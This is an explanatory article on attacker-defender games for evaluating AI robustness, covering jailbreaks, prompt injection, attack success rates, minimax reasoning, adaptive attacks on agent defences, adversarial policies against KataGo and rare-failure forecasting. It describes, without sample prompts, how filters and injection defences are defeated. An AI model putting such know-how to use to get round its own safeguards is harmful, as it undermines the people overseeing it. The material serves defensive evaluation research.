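# Attacker–defender games for measuring the worst-case robustness of AI systems

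## What is an attacker–defender game, and what does it measure?

An attacker–defender game is a test of an AI system in which one party protects the system and another tries to get past that protection. Whoever runs the test decides beforehand what each side may do, what each side knows, and how to score the outcome. The idea has roots in statistics, cryptography and spam filtering. Researchers now apply it to image classifiers, game-playing programs, chatbots, and software agents that read e-mail or run code for a user. The game measures how much harm gets through when someone is trying to cause it. An ordinary benchmark measures how well a system does on inputs not chosen to break it, and a system can do very well on one test and badly on the other.

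### The parts of the game

For example, a developer might offer the public a language model that answers questions, but not want it to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The developer therefore adds a filter, a second, smaller model that reads each incoming message and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. The developer is the defender, whose moves are choosing a filter, training it and setting the score above which it blocks. The attacker is a user who wants the forbidden answer and whose moves are messages. After a refusal, the attacker may reword the request and try again. The payoff is a number assigned to the result. In the simplest version, the attacker gains 1 if the model gives the harmful answer and 0 if it does not, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

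A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to divert the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack defeats, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. A jailbreak usually yields harmful text, while an injection may leak private data, delete files or send e-mails that the user never authorised. A filter that reads only the user's messages does not protect against injections.

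The threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may do, and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose the developer announces that the filter "stops jailbreaks", and somebody gets the forbidden answer by breaking into the developer's server and switching the filter off. The claim is too vague to tell whether this refutes it. An experiment could contradict a more specific claim, such as that the filter stops users who send up to 1,000 text messages and see only the replies. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute's reference vocabulary for the field, also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

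What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much it knows about the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's complete parameters and can compute how any small change to the input would change the output. A middle-level attacker can only send inputs, but sees the numerical scores behind each output. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text, as most chatbot users do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that white-box testing has become the most common choice in robustness research because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence's robustness.

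The standard argument for letting the attacker know the system's design dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. This applied to the tables, code books and machines, but not to the key. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many people carry the equipment, the army may lose a copy in any engagement. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system." *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which security rests on the choice of key alone and the designer assumes that everything else is public.

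The principle applies only roughly to AI. A filter has no obvious counterpart to a cipher's short key, which users can replace at will, because replacing a filter's parameters means retraining it. Developers do still keep some details secret. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the filters that the AI company Anthropic built around its Claude models, but omits certain details to preserve the system's security. This is a sensible precaution, but if a filter does well only against attackers who lack those details, the test result depends on their secrecy as well as on the filter.

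### What an attack success rate counts

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, on which the attacker succeeds. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful question. The two rates can differ greatly because an attacker may make hundreds of attempts at one goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates mostly count goals, and that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

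The number 392 comes from a real comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. An earlier study had reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for the other, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first drew 392 responses for each goal and the second drew one. They then sent a smaller Llama 2 model a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak technique, sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output highly random, and got at least one success on 83% of the goals. In another group's evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated tries may account for most of the 88%. Llama 2 is an old model, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary from one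 try to the next.

Somebody, or some program, also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate that the tester should expect to observe is then

observed rate = t·α + f·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rates can still be 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes on the first system, while the shares are 76% and 16% on the second. A reader would think the second system is safer, even though the difference comes entirely from the judge.

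Changing the threat model undermines comparisons more than either of these does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives the example of two attack success rates, one for triggering behaviour that an attacker hid in a model during training and one for degrading the model's performance with a visual patch. These rates measure different risks.

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without reference to the defence under test. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or optimises attacks against that particular defence. Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two defences for agents. One, Spotlighting, marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it; the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attacks, which came with the benchmark, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while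 an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The 1% figure correctly measured how the defences handled those particular attacks, but it was a very poor guide to what an attacker who knew about the defences could do.

### Average case and worst case

Once the counting is settled, a tester who tries several attacks still has to reach one verdict from several rates. The table below uses invented numbers for two filters and three attacks. Each entry is the share of attempts that the filter lets through.

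| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 5% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Defence B | 30% | 30% | 35% | 31.7% | 35% |

Defence A has the better average and defence B has the better worst case. To write the difference in symbols, let L(d, a) be the loss when defence d meets attack a, which here is the entry in the table. If attacks arrive with fixed frequencies P(a), the expected loss of a defence is

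E[L(d, a)] = Σₐ P(a) · L(d, a).

In words: multiply the loss from each attack by how often that attack comes, and add up. This is the measure of average-case robustness. Worst-case robustness drops the frequencies and looks for the largest loss among the set 𝒜 of attacks that the threat model permits:

max L(d, a), over all a in 𝒜.

A defender who cares about the worst case picks the defence for which this maximum is smallest. The loss that the defender can then guarantee is the minimax value of the game, and in the table it is 35%. (With other numbers, the order of moves and the use of chance would also matter.)

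The average in the table gives each attack a weight of one third, and A's lead depends on that choice. If attack 3 makes up a share w of all attempts, A lets through 5 + 75w percent and B lets through 30 + 5w percent. These are equal at w = 5/14, so A loses its lead if attack 3 rises from a third of attempts to about 36%. Anyone who notices that attack 3 works has every reason to use nothing else. A fixed distribution is a problem here because attackers move towards whatever gets through, which makes the frequencies depend on the defence.

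The maximum also depends on an assumption about which attacks belong in the set 𝒜. If a fourth attack gets past B 90% of the time and past A only 10% of the time, then A has the better worst case. A tester who has overlooked that attack will report, in good faith, that B's worst case is 35%.

The rule of minimising the largest loss, called maximin when stated in terms of gains, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) considers an experimenter who must act without knowing the true state of the world. An experimenter who knows the probability of each state can minimise the average risk. When those probabilities are unknown or don't exist, Wald thought it seemed generally reasonable to minimise the maximum risk instead. He described this as a two-player game in which Nature picks the true state and the experimenter picks a decision procedure. Wald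 had introduced the principle in a paper before the Second World War, and the MacTutor history of mathematics archive records a disagreement over how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Preparing for Nature's worst choice can seem too pessimistic, because Nature has no stake in the experimenter's losses. Wald's rule fits jailbreaks better than many of the problems he devised it for, because a person writing a jailbreak wants the defence to fail.

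### Why usefulness has to enter the payoff

A third defence, C, could be added to the table. It is a filter that blocks every message, so it lets through 0% of each attack. It beats A and B both on average and in the worst case, and no cleverer attacker can change that. But C also makes the model useless, and a payoff that counts only successful attacks still gives it a perfect score.

The remedy is to charge the defender for lost usefulness as well. The common measure is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. A tester can set a ceiling on it and compare only the defences that stay below, or can put a price on it and rank defences by

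max L(d, a) + λ · R(d),

where R(d) is the false refusal rate and λ says how bad a blocked harmless request is compared with a successful attack. At λ = 1, defence C scores 100%, while B with a false refusal rate of 1% scores 36%. Nothing in the mathematics supplies λ. It is a judgement about what the system is for.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) is an early example that modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary could alter spam but not legitimate mail. It gained 20 points for each spam message that reached a reader and, in the simplest version, lost 1 point for each word it added to disguise the message, so adding more than 20 words would lose it points overall. The classifier earned 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message it missed, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run,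 for each legitimate message it blocked. Each side knew how the other was scored. Finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, was generally intractable, so in most of the paper each side moved only once.

They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty at 10, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. When the adversary added words, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the adversary's best reply missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

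If we convert these counts into points per message, where a perfect filter scores 1, the standard filter scores 0.93 on untouched mail and 0.66 under attack. Having no filter scores 0.67, so under attack the standard filter is slightly worse than none. The filter that anticipates the adversary scores 0.94, and one that blocks everything scores about −8.2. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points per blocked legitimate message also made the standard filter miss more spam in untouched mail, 165 messages instead of 94.

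The filter recovered to 93 against a single attacker whose method its designers knew exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek made the first objection to the paper, that it is unrealistic to assume a spammer knows the classifier perfectly. They studied instead how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Their objection is fair if the goal is to forecast what spammers will do next month, but a worst-case measurement should still assume that the attacker knows the filter, as Kerckhoffs argued. Their own algorithms reverse-engineered simple filters efficiently, which suggests that an attacker's ignorance does not protect a filter for long.

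Developers of language models now report both sides of the payoff. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested prioritized robustness and refused far more than later versions did. In an automated evaluation of a later version, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without the filters. This was a static test, because the attacks came from a fixed collection. The filters also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these increases had limited the system's viability for deployment, and describes a successor that flags 0.05% of real traffic. On a service with a million requests a day, these rates amount to 3,800 extra refusals for the earlier system and 500 flagged requests for its successor. Some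 of those requests may have been harmful, so the refusal rate on real traffic only approximates the false refusal rate.

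## Why judge a defence by its strongest attacker rather than a typical one?

Scoring by the worst case can favour a defence that does worse against other attacks. In the invented table above, defence B scores better on the worst case even though it lets through six times as many of attacks 1 and 2 as defence A does. A developer who mostly sees those two attacks might reasonably prefer A. The arguments for choosing B anyway depend on facts about attackers that hold only in some settings, so it helps to consider each argument separately.

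### The arguments for the worst case

Attackers choose their inputs, so an average over a fixed mix of attacks soon goes out of date. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give attackers' choice of inputs as a reason to care about failures that almost never occur by chance. If a model fails on one in a billion randomly drawn inputs, ordinary testing will probably miss the failure, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it every time.

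Attackers can also retry. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same calculation used in the Llama 2 comparison above. With p = 1%, this chance is about 63% after 100 attempts and reaches 99% after 459. A filter that stops 99% of attempts therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can automate hundreds of them, unless something limits the number of tries.

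Other people copy successful attacks. An attack that takes expertise and a lot of computing to find may take neither to repeat, so typical attackers may soon be as dangerous as the strongest attacker is today. The Go experiments below include a well-documented case.

The last argument is that the average is a poor summary when a single success could be disastrous. It is sensible for attacks such as spam, where each message that reaches an inbox does little harm and the defender can add up the losses. After 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant had failed, the software developer Willison (2026) still advised against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. Even if the 6,000 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up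 to 0.05% per attempt, and that bound would apply only to attackers like the ones who tried.

### When attempts are not independent

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success. In practice, some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others, and a request that has failed 50 times is probably one of the hard ones. The table shows three ways the chance per attempt could average 1%. Each entry is the share of attack goals the attacker achieves at least once.

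| How the 1% is spread over goals | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Chances vary widely (a beta distribution with α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a fixed average, variation between goals lowers the success rate over many attempts. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who repeats the same kind of attempt. Published results fall well below it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong prompt injection succeeded against that Anthropic model, which has since been superseded, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate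 would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, and it would have reached 63% after only 21.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this variation into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-attempt chances θ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N the share of goals on which the attacker succeeds is then approximately

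1 − C · N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The parameter α describes how many goals have chances close to zero, and it sets how fast the resisting share shrinks as attempts accumulate.

In tests on 159 harmful requests, with three attack techniques, two target models and two judges, the method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates because it gives a request that failed in all 100 attempts a zero chance of success, however many more attempts are made.

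The strongest attacker can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, a trained generator of adversarial text beat random changes to spelling and capitalisation on the first attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained generator. A tester who allowed only one attempt per goal would have misidentified the worst-case attack.

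Real attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, because their chance of success then rises from one attempt to the next. Defenders can limit the number of attempts by closing an account after a few suspicious messages. The threat model should specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what happens after a failed one.

Some testers count a request as successfully attacked only if all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does this, so its expected success rate is the average of θᵏ instead of the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ, where θ is the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. This measures an attack's reliability, which matters to someone who gets only one chance. It would greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying and recognise success.

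### Superhuman Go programs and the attackers that beat them

Go is a favourable setting for testing whether a system with good enough average performance will also have an acceptable worst case, because the best programs far surpass humans, each side has a limited set of legal moves, and the game is already adversarial. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and the team estimated that at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

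Under the threat model, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The team trained an attacking program on games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and working up to the latest. The attacker learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

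A second attacker, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat this attacker, so it was not winning by being good at Go.

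One author, an expert player, then learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people reproduced the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs. But the trained attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two programs it had not trained on. People who understood the idea seem to have used it against other programs much more successfully than the program that first found it.

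KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. In a test reported in a later version of the paper, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even at 32 visits. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

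*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested whether three more serious defences would hold. Each defence faced attackers that predated it and attackers trained afterwards.

| Defence | Win rate of an earlier attacker | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 91% at 512 visits with a different attack |
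| The same, continued to May 2024 with positions from the new attacks | not reported here | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | low single digits | 42% at 65,536 visits; 81% at 512 visits for a separately trained attacker |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 91% attack was a new kind of attack. KataGo gave away two stones for no gain, and the rule against repeating a position then barred it from recapturing. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

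In the alternating scheme, the team trained the defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this nine times. Each defender usually learned to beat the attacker it had trained against. The separately trained attacker had never played the intermediate defenders, and training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the final defender. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

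The third defence tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. KataGo and similar programs used these networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The team trained a vision transformer, which lacks that built-in emphasis on neighbourhoods, to play Go at professional strength. It also lost to the ring attack, which leaves training by self-play as a likely cause.

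These win rates put a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains over the game's equilibrium value. Nobody can calculate a best response for a game as large as Go, but it would do at least as well as any known attacker. If an attacker wins 97% of games, the worst case is therefore at least that bad, whereas a 4% win rate proves very little because a better attacker may exist.

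The two studies are strong evidence that average performance, even far above human level, does not guarantee a good worst case. They also support the argument about copying, although the Go players were motivated by fun rather than crime. They are weaker evidence of how hard attacks are in practice, because both teams let the attacker practise at length against a frozen copy of its victim, which few attackers of a commercial service can do. But a fixed set of attacks was clearly a misleading test in Go, and Nasr and colleagues found the same when they re-tested twelve published defences for language models.

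### The case against

The best-known critique of worst-case testing came from within the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined work on image classifiers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change its pixels only by less than a small, set numerical distance. Dozens of papers had used these rules, and many cited security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example.

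A defence that is optimal against tiny pixel changes may do nothing against attackers who have other options, and Gilmer and colleagues give persuasive examples. Someone trying to fool a self-driving car can knock a stop sign over instead of adding the subtle stickers that researchers had worried about. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers will tolerate it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues also completely defeated a leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under the standard rules, by altering the background and leaving the digit legible. Drawing a line at random across the image also worked, after a median of six tries.

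This objection is right about the rules, but it is really an argument about which attacks belong in the set 𝒜. If the set is badly chosen, the worst case over it is a bad measure, and the remedy is to choose a better set. Jailbreaks and prompt injections avoid much of this problem because the attacker can write almost any text, so 𝒜 need not be limited to text that resembles an innocent message.

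A second complaint is that testers cannot measure the worst case. Finding the most damaging small change to an image is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Testers use approximate searches, and when a search does badly, the defence looks stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. They recommended testing on families of image changes that the developer held out from training, which gives a more repeatable result.

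A search for the worst case gives only a lower bound on how badly a defence can fail, so it is wrong to report that bound as "the worst case". The bound is still useful for rejecting defences, since one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but no number of failed attacks can prove it robust. Robustness to held-out changes is easier to measure, but those tests cover only random or pre-selected inputs. Gilmer and colleagues themselves noted evidence that random changes affect a model's output less than deliberately chosen ones do.

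Many of the defences Gilmer and colleagues reviewed also made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. An attacker who submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong would therefore do better against the defended model than against the original. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that developers should assume a higher error rate on ordinary images makes a system less secure.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed and said so in a section of his own. He argued that how many errors exist matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them. It is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, he wrote, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Let π be the share of inputs that come from attackers, c the increase in ordinary errors that a defence causes, and b the reduction in errors under attack. The defence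 lowers the overall error rate if

π · b > (1 − π) · c.

In his example, one defence was worth having only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which implies that b was about 13 times c. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. The errors under attack came from a single ten-step search, so a stronger search might have raised the threshold by shrinking b. The calculation also treats π as fixed, although a successful attack tends to attract more attackers.

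The final objection is that most attackers are unskilled, so ranking defences by their worst case may put them in the wrong order. Suppose attack 3 in the earlier table takes skill and makes up only 2% of attempts. Defence A then lets through 6.5% of all attempts and defence B lets through 30.1%, yet B has the better worst-case score. For spam or petty fraud, choosing B would be a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about malware detectors, which can be worth running even though a determined malware author could evade them, as long as few have a reason to try.

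The reply to this objection is that skilled attacks may spread or cause most of the harm. If someone publishes a tool that packages the skilled attack, that attack's share of attempts could quickly pass about 36%, the point at which A loses its lead. And if skilled attackers are the ones trying to cause a disaster, their 2% of attempts may account for nearly all of the expected damage. Neither condition holds everywhere, so the objection defeats worst-case scoring as a universal rule, but not for severe harms.

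### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A third quantity, between the average and the maximum, is the probability of a failure too rare to show up in a normal test. Developers need it because test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day.

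Their method starts by measuring each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small positive p even if the model refused it the first few times. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out the values near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail of such scores has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is large enough. The team fits a and b to the ten highest-scoring test queries. To forecast the riskiest query among n, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the answer back into a probability.

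Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. They had another model write 100,000 queries per substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test set, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of this work they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because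 they would make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete responses and checked them for useful content, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). The forecasts were also right in 75% of cases about whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

Wu and Hilton define the problem more precisely. They estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token when inputs are drawn from a specified probability distribution. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then allowed each estimation method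 only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to be the top choice even once under random sampling.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, each success counts with weight p(x)/q(x), so

probability of the output = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[the model gives the output],

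where the last factor is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. The correction is exact in principle, but the method has to find inputs that cause the failure, and that is the same job an attacker does.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, avoids that search. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's internal state on the random inputs and splits each state into two statistically uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the rare output. This works well only if the parts are close to independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the experiments, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling.

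*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-tested these methods and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it never found an input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had handled zeros by adjusting all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu introduced a scoring rule that accepts zeros and a new method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For instance, eight steps that each have a one in ten chance give a combined probability of one in 100 million.

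When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, their method came first on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. The best estimator therefore depends on which error is worse for the developer. All of this work used tiny models and single tokens, which is very different from estimating the chance that an agent does something catastrophic over a day's work.

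These estimates also all depend on an input distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for later work. Wu and Hilton need a distribution that they can write down. A failure estimated at one in a billion has that probability only under the assumed distribution, and an attacker who sends only the failing input has replaced that distribution. As a partial solution, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some small probability. An accurate estimate above zero would then show that a failing input exists, but not how easily an attacker could find it.

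### Which decisions call for which measure

A developer deciding whether to release a system that could help cause mass casualties or take irreversible actions should judge it by the worst case. The test should allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and count success per goal rather than per attempt. The measured success rate is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve, so a high rate is a good reason to hold the release, but a low rate is convincing only to the extent that the search for attacks was thorough.

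Evaluators should still judge each product only by attacks it could face. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, another superseded Anthropic model, resisted a prompt injection in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the attack's success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Judging the coding tool by the worse of the two results would count against it a weakness that appeared in the other product.

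For high-volume, low-harm problems such as spam, the average over attacks that actually arrive is a better guide than the strongest attack, provided that the operator counts the harm of blocking legitimate users and updates the average as attackers change. Rare-failure estimates are useful to a developer who wants to know whether ordinary use at full scale will produce failures that a small trial did not. They can also help the developer decide how much to test, since a forecast that rises steeply with the number of queries is a reason to test more thoroughly before release.

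## Does it matter who moves first, and does randomness help the defender?

In worst-case scoring, the attacker chooses an attack after the defender has chosen a defence. The reverse order can give a very different result. An example uses the invented filters A and B from the first section, plus the fourth attack mentioned there, which gets past A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Worst case |
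|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Defence B | 30% | 30% | 35% | 90% | 90% |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. The attacker's best response is attack 3 against filter A and attack 4 against filter B. If the defender commits first, A is the better choice, with a loss of 80%. If the attacker commits first, the defender can pick the better filter against that attack, so the attacker's best choice is attack 3, which succeeds only 35% of the time. A game in which one side commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.

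Moving second never hurts. In symbols,

max over a of [min over d of L(d, a)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of L(d, a)].

For any defence d₀ and attack a₀, the smallest loss a defender can get against a₀ is at most L(d₀, a₀), which is at most the largest loss an attacker can inflict on d₀. This is true in particular for the attack that makes the first quantity largest and the defence that makes the last one smallest, so the maximin value is at most the minimax value.

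Attackers can study a released system before they attack it, so a test of a published defence should follow the right-hand side. A static test is closer to the left-hand side, because the attacks are fixed first and a developer who knows them can choose the defence that handles them best. In the example, a benchmark containing only attack 4 would give a loss of 10%, and the hardest single-attack benchmark would give 35%, while an attacker who moves second causes a loss of 80%. The developer can patch the filter later, but attackers can study each new version too.

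No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the attacker uses attack 3, the defender prefers B. The attacker then prefers attack 4, so the defender switches to A, and the attacker returns to attack 3. A mixed strategy, which chooses among several strategies at random with set probabilities, avoids this cycle. If the defender runs A on a share q of messages and B on the rest, attack 3 succeeds with probability 0.35 + 0.45q and attack 4 with probability 0.90 − 0.80q. At q = 0.44, both attacks succeed 54.8% of the time.

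The attacker can guarantee the same 54.8% by using attack 3 with probability 0.64 and attack 4 with probability 0.36. The two mixed strategies form an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. Either side could announce its probabilities without losing anything. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game with finitely many strategies and directly opposed payoffs has an equilibrium of this kind, so the two sides of the inequality are equal once both players may randomise.

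### A three-point example

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each input is a point on a line, and its correct label is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Inputs with label −1 all lie at 0. Half of the inputs with label +1 lie at −1, and the other half at +1. The attacker may move each input by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers,

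f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2,

and each answers +1 when its result is positive and −1 when it is negative. So f₁ answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ only to the right of 1/2.

A classifier's risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Without an attacker, f₁ is right at −1 and 0 and wrong at +1. A quarter of the inputs lie at +1, so its ordinary risk is 1/4.

An attacker who knows that the defender uses f₁ moves the inputs at 0 to −1, where f₁ answers +1, and the inputs at −1 to 0, where f₁ answers −1. The attacker leaves the inputs at +1 alone because f₁ already gets them wrong. Every answer is now wrong, so the adversarial risk is 1. The same holds for f₂ with left and right exchanged.

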